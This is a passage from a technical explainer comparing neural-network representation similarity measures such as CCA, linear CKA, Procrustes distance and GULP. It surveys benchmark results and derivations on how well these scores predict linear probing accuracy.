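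Both groups offer corrections. Chun and colleagues remove the terms that count a neuron twice. Kang and colleagues assume that the population's variances follow a power law, estimate how much the components have mixed, and use this to infer the original correlations. In simulations with a true similarity of 1, their method gave a similarity close to 1 with about 20 neurons. When they used only 20 of the 103 neurons recorded from the visual area V2, it also gave higher similarities than the raw scores. The true similarity for those recordings is unknown, so only the simulations show that the correction is accurate.

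Researchers who study artificial networks can avoid this problem by using every unit. Morcos and colleagues sampled 128 filters from each network when they compared networks of different widths, so the problem may have affected their comparison. The direction of the error supports their view that sampling would make wide networks look less similar.

### Should a score ignore linear maps?

Raghu and colleagues argued for invariance because the next layer can undo an invertible linear map. If X becomes XA, replacing that layer's weights W with A⁻¹W leaves its output the same, and an unpenalised linear probe can adjust in the same way. On this view, X and XA contain the same usable information, so a similarity score should not distinguish between them.

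This objection applies to CKA even for very simple changes. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The canonical correlations also stay the same, but linear CKA changes because the unit's variance is now a hundred times larger.

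However, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes a result by Godfrey and colleagues that only reorderings and positive rescalings of units pass through ReLU in this way. A network therefore cannot generally turn X into XA just by adjusting the weights that feed the layer. Although the next layer could undo any invertible A, training runs do not necessarily differ by arbitrary linear maps.

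Kornblith and colleagues objected to CCA mainly because training depends on scale. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions with the largest variance, so if training stops early, the solution depends on how the layer is scaled. In a linear model, stretching the activations changes this process, but rotating them does not. They therefore wanted a score that, like linear CKA, stays the same when activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled but can change when they are stretched unequally.

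They also found that scale is consistent across training runs. When they plotted images by a layer's two largest principal components, two networks with different starting weights produced similar plots. The Transformers are a more direct example, since rescaling their units by the learned factors raised linear CKA's matching accuracy from 78.6% to 95.6%. Mean CCA stayed at 85.3% because rescaling units does not affect it.

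A similarity measure should ignore invertible linear maps when the question is what an unpenalised linear probe could read from a layer, because those maps don't change what the probe can read, but not when the question is whether two training runs arrived at the same geometry. Probes with a penalty, or with only a few passes of training, fall in between, and so does ridge CCA. Kornblith and colleagues showed that suitably normalised ridge CCA equals mean squared CCA when both ridge terms are zero and approaches linear CKA when both are very large. If only one term grows and the other stays at zero, it approaches linear regression.

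### Why labels are a different case

Layer-to-label CCA uses the same mathematics, but several causes of the failure are weaker or absent. Comparing two layers of 4,096 units each means averaging 4,096 correlations, many of them for directions that have little variance and may differ between training runs. With ten classes, layer-to-label CCA averages only nine correlations, each for a difference between classes. Directions unrelated to the labels can add noise to the fit, but they do not add correlations to the average.

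Scoring on held-out inputs also removes the advantage wide layers had in the matching test, because projections fitted to noise give correlations near zero on new inputs. A wide layer may still score too low if there are too few inputs to fit it well, but a probe trained on the same inputs would have a similar problem.

Held-out scoring alone does not overcome the theorem's limit on wide layers. If a layer has more units than there are fitting inputs, many weight vectors fit the labels perfectly, and plain CCA provides no way to choose among them. Adding a ridge term selects one by penalizing large weights. This makes the score depend on the layer's scale, so the theorem no longer applies.

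Matching layers and choosing a layer to probe also place different demands on a score. If the fifth and sixth layers encode a property equally well, a score that doesn't distinguish them fails the matching test, but this doesn't matter to someone choosing between them for probing. Conversely, a score that matches every layer correctly may not indicate which one is best to probe.

Linear CKA would be a poor substitute for CCA on layers A and B, the earlier examples with the same class means but different noise. From A to B, ρ² rises from 0.07 to 0.52, but linear CKA between the layer and the labels rises only from 0.05 to 0.07. Multiplying the output of B's second unit by ten raises linear CKA to 0.46, although this does not improve a linear probe. In Pasad's speech experiments, PWCCA with phone and word labels also predicted task performance better than linear CKA did.

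The evidence from RoBERTa and the speech models comes from transformers with layers of equal width. CCA also matched layers well in Kornblith and colleagues' translation models, which were transformers of this kind. Convolutional networks would be a harder test of layer-to-label CCA. The original H-score, a CCA score for labels, failed in most layer-selection experiments on image models, but it used neither a ridge term nor held-out data. Scoring a convolutional network's layers with both precautions and comparing the scores with probe results would show whether the precautions are enough.

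## Testing similarity scores against differences in probing accuracy

The layer-matching test penalises a score for confusing two layers even if a probe would do equally well on both. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used probes to decide which differences matter, testing whether representations that a score rates as very different also differ in probing accuracy. On the language model BERT, CCA did moderately well, sometimes better than linear CKA and sometimes worse.

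### Procrustes distance

Ding and colleagues compared CCA and linear CKA with an older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance. It rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the mismatch that remains. Centre X and Y, and divide each by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The distance is then

d = min over R of ‖Y − XR‖² = 2 − 2 Σᵢ σᵢ

where R is any rotation or reflection and the σᵢ are the singular values of XᵀY. The distance is 0 if the layers differ only by a rotation, and 2 if no unit in one correlates with any unit in the other.

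Linear CKA squares the singular values that Procrustes distance uses, while CCA whitens both layers before computing them. If a shared direction has a tenth of the main direction's amplitude, Procrustes distance gives it 1/100 of the weight, as linear regression does. Procrustes distance therefore falls between CCA, which can overweight noise, and CKA, which can miss small but useful directions.

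### Changing the seed and deleting components

Ding and colleagues began with two simple tests, reasoning that a good similarity score should change little when only the random seed changes, and a lot when a representation loses information that a probe needs.

The first test used 12-layer BERT models with 768 units per layer, pretrained from different seeds. Each layer of one model was compared with every layer of the same model and of a second one, and the results were averaged over five pairs of models. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of the first model was farther from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of its own model. Linear CKA placed the two seventh layers closer together than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of the same model. Procrustes distance placed them closer together only when the comparison was with layers of the same model that were four or five apart.

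This is consistent with CCA's success at matching layers in translation models, because that test only compared layers across networks. A layer's highest-scoring match in another network can be the correct one even if every layer in its own network scores higher. Ding and colleagues suggest that training with a new seed mainly changes the low-variance directions, which layers of the same network tend to preserve. CCA gives these directions too much weight.

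For the second test, they deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and trained linear probes to classify SST-2 film reviews from what remained. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the typical distance between two seeds. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, where probing accuracy was 80% before deletion and guessing would give 50%.

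| Score | Components deleted when the change became detectable | Components left, approximately | Probing accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 23 | 63% |

PWCCA detected the loss of probing accuracy first, even though its large distances between seeds set a high threshold. But by then accuracy had already fallen by five percentage points, so even PWCCA was not very sensitive.

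Linear CKA can stay close to 1 even when a layer loses much of its variance. Suppose a hypothetical layer has 10 components with variance 10 each and 758 with variance 0.1 each. Deleting the 758 small components removes 43% of the variance, but linear CKA between the original and reduced layers is still 0.996. The Procrustes distance between them is 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the mean canonical correlation, averaged over the original 768 directions, falls to 0.01.

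### Correlating distance with the accuracy gap

The two tests rest on intuitions about which changes should matter. To replace these with measurements, Ding and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as depth or random seed.
2. Measure the accuracy of each one, and take the most accurate as the reference.
3. For every representation, compute its distance from the reference and the gap between their accuracies.
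4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

The best representation serves as the reference because two layers with equally low accuracy may make different mistakes and be far apart, which would make the correlation hard to interpret.

The table gives Spearman's rank correlation for each language experiment. The last three rows use the whole model's accuracy on unusual test data instead of a probe's accuracy.

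| What varied | Accuracy measured on | PWCCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | QNLI (probe) | 0.763 | 0.876 | 0.862 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | SST-2 (probe) | 0.829 | 0.905 | 0.890 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | SST-2 (probe) | 0.870 | 0.751 | 0.860 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.568 | 0.462 | 0.551 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.204 | 0.227 | 0.243 |
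| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.031 | 0.122 | 0.071 |

The first two rows cover all 12 layers of ten BERT models, or 120 representations. Kendall's τ on QNLI was 0.56 for PWCCA and 0.69 for CKA. This means that, ignoring ties, PWCCA ordered about 78% of pairs of representations the same way as their accuracy gaps, and CKA about 84%.

PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds could account for most of this difference. Suppose depth alone determines probing accuracy, and a score orders the layers within each model perfectly but rates all 12 layers of the reference's own model as more similar to the reference than any layer of the other nine models. Its rank correlation would be 0.82, close to what PWCCA achieved. This also means the depth experiment is not very demanding. Accuracy changes gradually with depth, so counting the layers between a representation and the reference might do well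 too.

Weighting the correlations did not help in this experiment. The plain mean of the canonical correlations scored 0.849 on QNLI and 0.857 on SST-2, higher than PWCCA on both. When components were deleted, however, the plain mean scored only about 0.75, compared with 0.87 for PWCCA.

Ding and colleagues also tested linear CKA and Procrustes distance on the layers of five ResNet-14 image classifiers. The scores' correlations with differences in probing accuracy were around 0.5 for probes that sorted photographs into 100 classes and 0.37 for probes that read house numbers. They could not compute PWCCA because the layers had more units than there were images, and CCA cannot tell layers apart in that case.

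### When the models differ only by seed

For the HANS experiment, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model on MNLI, a sentence-entailment task, using a different seed for each. The copies performed about equally well on ordinary examples. The HANS subset used here contains sentence pairs that share their words, but the second sentence does not follow from the first. A model that relies on word overlap gets these pairs wrong. The copies' accuracy on this subset ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

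The researchers computed the distances on ordinary MNLI sentences, without using the difficult pairs, but all three scores still correlated with the gaps in HANS accuracy. PWCCA did best on average. In layers 8 to 12, it did better than Procrustes distance, and Procrustes did better than CKA, by statistically significant margins. In the last layer, PWCCA's correlation was 0.57 and CKA's was 0.19. Some of the sensitivity to seeds that had counted against PWCCA in the first test evidently reflects real differences in behaviour.

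In an experiment with 100 smaller BERT models that varied both the pretraining and the fine-tuning seed, every score was poor at predicting differences in accuracy on two stress tests, one on antonyms and one on numerical reasoning. On the numerical test, the correlations in most layers were not statistically significant. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance also failed on 100 image classifiers tested on corrupted photographs, with average correlations of about 0.06. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less in these experiments than on HANS, or that differences from two sources of randomness are harder to separate.

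### Why comparing with labels is easier

When Xie and colleagues compared RoBERTa's layers directly with the labels of QNLI and SST-2, CCA's correlations with probing performance were almost 0.99. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those of Ding and colleagues, who reported rank correlations across ten networks rather than Pearson correlations for one. But there are good reasons to expect layer-to-layer scores to correlate less strongly with probing performance.

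A layer-to-layer score is computed without the labels. Suppose two layers have 768 directions each, of which only one separates the classes in a two-class task. If the layers share only that direction, a linear probe does equally well on both, yet their mean canonical correlation is just 0.001. If they share every direction except that one, the mean is 0.999, but a probe may be accurate on one layer and no better than guessing on the other. Layer-to-label CCA would detect the difference in the second case and find none in the first.

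The distance between two representations doesn't depend on the task, while probing accuracy does. If probing accuracy is highest at layer 10 for sentiment and at layer 4 for parts of speech, the difference in accuracy between the two layers changes sign from one task to the other, but the distance between them stays the same. Ding and colleagues therefore expected correlations well below 1 on any single task, and looked for a score that did consistently well on many. They preferred Procrustes distance, which was rarely the best but usually close to it.

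A distance also doesn't show which of two layers is better. Ding and colleagues found the reference by measuring the accuracy of every representation, and anyone who had done that would already know which layer to use. Distances could save work only if a good layer were already known, for example from another model, and the aim were to find others like it, whereas layer-to-label CCA doesn't require a known good layer.

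One could avoid these problems by defining the distance between two layers as the difference in their accuracy on a few probing tasks. Ding and colleagues mention an earlier proposal of this kind, but object that a few probes may miss other differences. In the HANS experiment, for example, models that performed alike on ordinary data differed widely on unusual data.

### Results across more kinds of models

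The ReSi benchmark, by Klabunde and colleagues, extended this work to more scores and to 14 architectures for graphs, language and images. One of its six tests follows Ding and colleagues' approach, but compares every pair of models instead of choosing a reference model. Klabunde and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their seed, and correlated the similarity of their last hidden layers with the difference in the models' own accuracy. This test is closer to the 2021 experiments in which every score failed than to the one on layer depth.

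PWCCA correlated poorly with differences in probing accuracy. Its correlations ranged from −0.33 to 0.23 over the 23 combinations of model and dataset for which it gave a result, counting only the language results based on the token passed to the classifier. A negative correlation means that models with more similar representations differed more in accuracy. Other scores were also often weak. For BERT on SST-2, SVCCA, linear CKA and Procrustes distance all had slightly negative correlations. The clearest exception was a large vision transformer trained on 100 classes of photographs, where SVCCA reached 0.82, Procrustes distance 0.88 and linear CKA 0.90, while PWCCA gave no result. A few runs that ended with much lower accuracy than the rest could produce such high correlations, because the scores would then have a large difference to detect.

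Two models can have the same accuracy but make mistakes on different inputs, so another ReSi test measures how much their predicted probabilities differ on each input. For BERT on SST-2, the correlation with this difference was 0.47 for SVCCA and 0.48 for linear CKA, but −0.32 for PWCCA.

The small number of inputs may explain PWCCA's result. Klabunde and colleagues used the SST-2 validation set, which has 872 sentences, while BERT has 768 units. By the formula for unrelated layers, chance would give a mean squared CCA of 768/871, or 0.88, so real differences could change the score only slightly. SVCCA reduces this problem by dropping low-variance directions. On MNLI, which has almost 10,000 validation examples, the chance level is only 0.08, and PWCCA's correlation rose to 0.22. Some PWCCA results are missing because the program computed negative variances and could not take their square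 roots. Larger samples and ridge terms would make the comparison fairer to CCA.

Three other tests measured how well a similarity score could group models by how they were trained. The results below, for ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes, are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation.

| Difference in training | PWCCA | SVCCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
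| Share of random labels | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Reliance on a coloured dot that gives away the class | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amount of noise added to images | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

PWCCA and SVCCA gave quite different results here, although CCA variants produced similar layer profiles in Pasad's speech experiments. PWCCA did much worse on BERT than on ResNet-18, scoring between 0.27 and 0.35 on the same three tests with SST-2.

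Over the whole benchmark, CCA scores generally ranked below scores that align the two representations, scores that compare similarities between inputs, and scores that compare each input's nearest neighbours. No score was best everywhere. Linear CKA came first for language models, eighth for image models and 11th for graph models, while Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half.

### Scores that allow more flexible mappings

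CCA also came last in a recent comparison of image models. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared the penultimate layers of 35 models trained on ImageNet. They grouped the models into six families by architecture and training method, and asked whether each score rated models of the same family as more similar than models of different families. They measured the separation by

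d′ = (mean similarity within families − mean similarity between families) / s

where s is the square root of the average of the two variances. A larger d′ means that the two sets of similarities overlap less.

| Score | What it compares or allows | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | Dissimilarities between pairs of inputs | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Similarities between pairs of inputs | 3.91 |
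| Soft matching | Pairing units, including partial matches | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotation or reflection | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | Any linear map from one layer to the other | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | Linear maps on both layers | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | Linear maps on both layers, after dropping faint directions | 1.02 |

Scores that map one representation onto another separated model families less well as the permitted mapping became more flexible. A flexible mapping can remove differences in how two models arrange the same information, and these differences help identify a model's family.

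Wu and colleagues trained no probes, so this ranking doesn't show which score would best predict probing accuracy. Two families may arrange their representations differently and still support equally good linear probes. A high CCA score for them would then be correct, but it would lower CCA's rank in this comparison. Wu and colleagues raise the possibility that linearly accessible information is more alike across families than geometry is, but they don't settle whether this or a weakness of the scores explains the result.

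They also compared brain regions, using scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. They excluded both CCA variants from this analysis because the scans had so many measurement points relative to the number of photographs that the CCA scores were inflated.

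## What similarity between two layers implies about decoding

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that mean squared CCA and linear CKA both measure how well the predictions of two linear readouts agree, averaged over many possible targets. This helps explain why similarity scores should be related to probe results, whereas benchmarks can only show how closely the two track each other. Because these scores are averages, a high one gives some information about probes in general but may give little about the particular probe a researcher wants to train.

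### The trace formula

Let X and Y be the centred representations of the same n inputs in two layers, and let z be a target, a list of n numbers to predict. A linear readout of X predicts Xw, where w is a vector of weights on the units. Harvey and colleagues choose the w that maximises

zᵀXw/n − ½ wᵀGw

The first term is large when the predictions rise and fall with the target. The second is a penalty, and the matrix G determines what it penalises. The formula for average agreement follows in five steps:

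1. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so Gw = Xᵀz/n and w = G⁻¹Xᵀz/n.
2. The prediction is Xw = K_X z, where K_X = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/n is a matrix with one row and one column per input.
3. The best readout of Y, with its own G, similarly predicts K_Y z.
4. The inner product of the two predictions is zᵀK_X K_Y z, which is large when they are large and point the same way.
5. A single number equals its own trace, and the factors inside a trace can rotate, so the inner product is also trace(K_X K_Y zzᵀ). Averaging over targets replaces zzᵀ with its mean, S.

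The average agreement is therefore

trace(K_X K_Y S)

If the target values for different inputs are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, S is the identity matrix and drops out. Dividing trace(K_X K_Y) by √(trace(K_X²) · trace(K_Y²)) then gives a score of 1 when the two readouts always make the same predictions.

### How the penalty selects the score

K_X multiplies the part of the target along the layer's i-th principal component by a factor gᵢ, which depends on that component's variance λᵢ and on the penalty.

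| G | What it penalises | gᵢ | Normalised agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Variance of the predictions | 1 | Mean squared CCA, for layers of equal width |
| I | Size of the weights | λᵢ | Linear CKA |
| T + εI | Both | λᵢ/(λᵢ + ε) | Ridge CCA |

With G = T, the readout is ordinary least-squares regression, and K_X projects the target onto the patterns that weighted sums of the units can produce. The trace of K_X K_Y is then the sum of the squared canonical correlations. If the layers have p₁ and p₂ units, the normalisation divides this sum by √(p₁p₂), whereas mean squared CCA divides it by the smaller width. If a layer of 64 units is contained in a layer of 256, their mean squared CCA is 1, but their normalised agreement is 0.5 because the wider layer can predict many targets that the narrower one cannot.

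With G = I, each unit's weight is its covariance with the target. For a two-class label, these weights are proportional to the difference between the class means, so the readout is a mass-mean probe. Linear CKA thus measures agreement between probes that use these covariances as weights.

The last row of the table shows why a ridge term moves CCA towards CKA. When ε is far below every variance in the layer, all the factors are close to 1. When ε is far above every variance, the factors are close to λᵢ/ε, and the normalisation cancels the common 1/ε. Kornblith and colleagues had reached the same two limits in their appendix without mentioning readouts. One of the normalisations they considered for ridge CCA divides by exactly √(trace(K_X²) · trace(K_Y²)).

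### The GULP distance

One can also measure how far apart the two predictions are. With uncorrelated targets of variance 1, the average squared distance between them is

‖K_X − K_Y‖² = trace(K_X²) + trace(K_Y²) − 2 trace(K_X K_Y)

For G = T + εI, this is the square of a distance that Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues had proposed two years earlier in *GULP* (2022). They first rescale each layer to total variance 1, so that the same ε has a comparable effect on both. If ε is zero, the distance is zero whenever an invertible linear map turns one layer into the other. If ε is positive, the distance is zero only if a rotation or reflection does so.

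Kornblith and colleagues had set ridge CCA aside partly because they saw no clear meaning in the regularised score. Boix-Adserà and colleagues reply that ε is the weight penalty of the probe being considered, and that varying it shows different aspects of the networks. They trained 400 fully connected networks on handwritten digits and compared their last hidden layers. With ε at 10⁻⁶, the distances mostly reflected how many independent directions each layer had. At 10⁻², the distances grouped networks by depth, and at 1 they closely resembled distances based on CKA.

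Boix-Adserà and colleagues define GULP as the largest difference between the two readouts' predictions over all targets of limited size, but their formula is an upper bound on that maximum. The largest squared difference for any single target of length 1 is the largest squared eigenvalue of K_X − K_Y, while the formula sums all the squared eigenvalues. Their proof takes the maximum separately for each input before averaging, which in effect allows a different worst target for each input. Harvey and colleagues interpret the formula as an average, and that interpretation is exact.

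In the main test of GULP, Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave 5,000 photographs random numerical labels and fitted ridge regressions to the last hidden layers of 37 image classifiers. For each ridge term, GULP with the same ε was the best at ranking pairs of classifiers by how much the regressions' predictions differed on other photographs. Random labels meet the assumption behind the formula, so this result mainly confirms the algebra. Predicting age from photographs of faces is a harder test. GULP did much better than the other scores at two of the four ridge terms and about as well as CKA and Procrustes distance at the other two. GULP had no particular advantage with logistic regression on random two-class labels, which matters for probing because most linear probes are logistic regressions.

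The best ridge term ε also depends on the comparison. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues repeated Ding and colleagues' experiments on BERT, large values of ε best predicted gaps in probing accuracy between layers, but small values better predicted which fine-tuned models would fail on HANS.

Harvey and colleagues proved that if the Procrustes distance between two layers is small after each has been multiplied by G⁻¹ᐟ², the average distance between their predictions must be small too. The reverse need not hold, because a difference spread over many dimensions hardly affects predictions of the average target. For example, suppose both K matrices have a trace of 1 and the squared Procrustes distance is 1, half its maximum. The average squared distance between predictions is then between 0.5 and 1.5 if K_X − K_Y has a participation ratio of 2, but between 0.02 and 0.06 if the ratio is 50.

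### High agreement and a failed probe

In a hypothetical dataset, each input has eleven yes-or-no properties, coded as +1 and −1, and each of the 2,048 possible combinations appears once. Layers X and Y have ten units each. In both layers, the first nine units encode properties 1 to 9, each with variance 1. The tenth unit has variance 0.1 and encodes property 10 in layer X and property 11 in layer Y.

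The canonical correlations are nine ones and a zero, so mean squared CCA is 0.9. A linear probe for property 10 is always correct on layer X, but on layer Y its best weights are all zero and it performs at chance.

Adding a ridge term makes the layers look more alike:

| ε | Average agreement | Size of X's prediction of property 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.914 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.967 | 0.50 |
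| 1 | 0.996 | 0.09 |
| Very large | 0.999 | Close to 0 |

The bottom row shows linear CKA. Layer X's prediction shrinks as ε grows but keeps the right sign, so a probe that classifies by sign is still 100% accurate on X and 50% accurate on Y in every row. The score rises because the readouts respond less to the faint units, which are the only units that differ between the layers.

A high average does not rule out such a case. For plain CCA between layers of equal width, the two layers' best predictions of a target of length 1 can be up to √(1 − ρ²) apart, where ρ is the smallest canonical correlation. The correlation between a layer's best prediction and the target can differ between the layers by at most this distance. To guarantee a difference of no more than 0.1 on every target, ρ has to be at least 0.995. In the example ρ is zero, so there is no guarantee.

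Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst agreement over all targets, but the worst case is of limited use. If there are more inputs than units, some targets are uncorrelated with every unit in one of the layers. That layer's prediction is then zero, and so is the agreement, which means the worst case is zero or below even for two nearly identical layers.

### Which targets count

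The formula reduces to CCA or CKA only if S is the identity matrix. This assumes that the target value for one photograph carries no information about the value for another, even if the two photographs are almost the same. Random labels satisfy this assumption, but most labels that researchers probe for do not. Two pictures of the same dog usually get the same label, and replacing one name with another rarely makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical.

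In the example, suppose each target is one of the eleven properties, with property 10 chosen half the time and the other ten sharing the remaining half equally. With G = T, the average agreement before normalisation is 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. The average squared length of the predictions is 0.95 for layer X and 0.5 for layer Y, so the normalised score is 0.45/√(0.95 × 0.5), or 0.65. The drop from 0.90 is due entirely to the change in targets, since both layers are the same as before.

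Harvey and colleagues suggest replacing the identity matrix with a matrix S under which similar inputs tend to have similar target values. A length scale sets how quickly the correlation between target values fades as inputs become less alike, and shrinking it to zero recovers the usual scores. They leave a full study to future work. Such a study would need a measure of similarity between inputs, and it is not obvious what that should be for sentences or photographs.

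### Agreement is not accuracy

Two readouts can agree closely even when both are almost useless. With uncorrelated targets, each layer in the example explains on average 10/2,047 of a target's variance, or about 0.5%. The same chance fit to random labels makes CCA overfit. The score of 0.9 measures how well the two sets of predictions match after normalisation has removed the effect of their small size.

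Readouts can also be equally accurate without agreeing. Suppose the target is the sum of properties 10 and 11, and layer X predicts one property while layer Y predicts the other. Each layer explains 50% of the variance, but their predictions are uncorrelated, so the agreement is zero. This limits how well any agreement score could do on Ding and colleagues' benchmark, which compares distances between layers with differences in accuracy.

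If z is a real label, there is no need to average over targets. One can compute zᵀK_X K_Y z for that label alone, though this still measures agreement between two layers. To measure how well one layer predicts the label, put the label itself in place of the second layer. With G = T, K_Y becomes zzᵀ/(zᵀz), and the trace formula gives

trace(K_X K_Y) = zᵀK_X z / zᵀz = R²

For two classes, this is the squared canonical correlation. For more classes, encoded as one-hot vectors, the trace is the H-score. For property 10, the result is 1 for layer X and 0 for layer Y, which matches the probe results. Layer-to-label CCA is a special case of the same formula, where the researcher chooses the labels as the target and the score measures how well the layer fits them instead of how well two layers agree.

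### A critique from 2026

Two layers that support the same readouts for every target may still distribute information differently across their units. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* that CKA and similar scores cannot detect such differences, and that researchers should not take a high score as evidence that two networks compute in the same way.

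An alternative is to compare the units instead of the inputs. Each unit becomes a point whose position reflects how it responds to all the inputs, and the resulting cloud of points is called the encoding manifold. In some networks the units form separate clusters, each specialised in one kind of input, while in others their responses vary continuously. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares two clouds by measuring how well the distances between points in one can be matched to those in the other.

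The main experiment used small convolutional networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, with 20 random seeds per condition. One condition added a loss that pushed units with the same preferred digit towards similar responses. The table compares each group with ordinary networks.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
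| Similarity of encoding manifolds | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

Neither CKA nor Procrustes R² differed significantly between the groups. The networks with the extra loss relied on more specialised sets of units for each digit. They also did slightly worse on blurred images, although the difference was not significant at any single level of blur. When Bertram and colleagues made the extra loss five times as strong, the CKA between these networks and an ordinary network fell to 0.936, so CKA does respond to a large enough change.

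They also chose about 100 units from larger populations, either spread across the encoding manifold or bunched into ten tight groups, and used CKA to compare each subset with its whole population. The 17 datasets included recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex as well as artificial networks. For the retina, CKA was 0.97 for the spread-out units and 0.98 for the bunched ones. The gap was larger in some artificial networks, but its direction varied. CKA was 0.85 for the spread-out units and 0.96 for the bunched ones in a vision transformer, compared with 0.94 and 0.85 in a model trained to predict neural activity. CKA is therefore a poor indicator of how the units are organised, though it is somewhat sensitive to which units are chosen.

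Bertram and colleagues' argument applies at least as strongly to CCA, which they did not test. Suppose one network has a unit for "3" and a unit for "7", and another has a unit for their sum and a unit for their difference. An invertible linear map connects the two pairs, so every canonical correlation is 1. CCA is invariant to more kinds of linear map than CKA is, so it misses more differences in what individual units represent.

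The experiments would have been poor tests of plain CCA. They compared the digit networks using more units (800) than images (500), so CCA could have given almost any pair a perfect score. It would also have given every subset of units a perfect score against its own population, because the population includes every unit in the subset.

The critique does not undermine using CCA to predict a linear probe's performance, since an unpenalised probe works equally well on either network. Bertram and colleagues say that their results do not invalidate these scores, and that earlier work, including Harvey and colleagues' paper, had already shown how closely the scores are tied to linear readouts. The organisation of the units, which CCA does not detect, would matter for a probe that can use only a few of them. For example, a probe restricted to one of the two units could use the sum in the second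 network to tell whether a digit is either a 3 or a 7, but could not do this in the first network.
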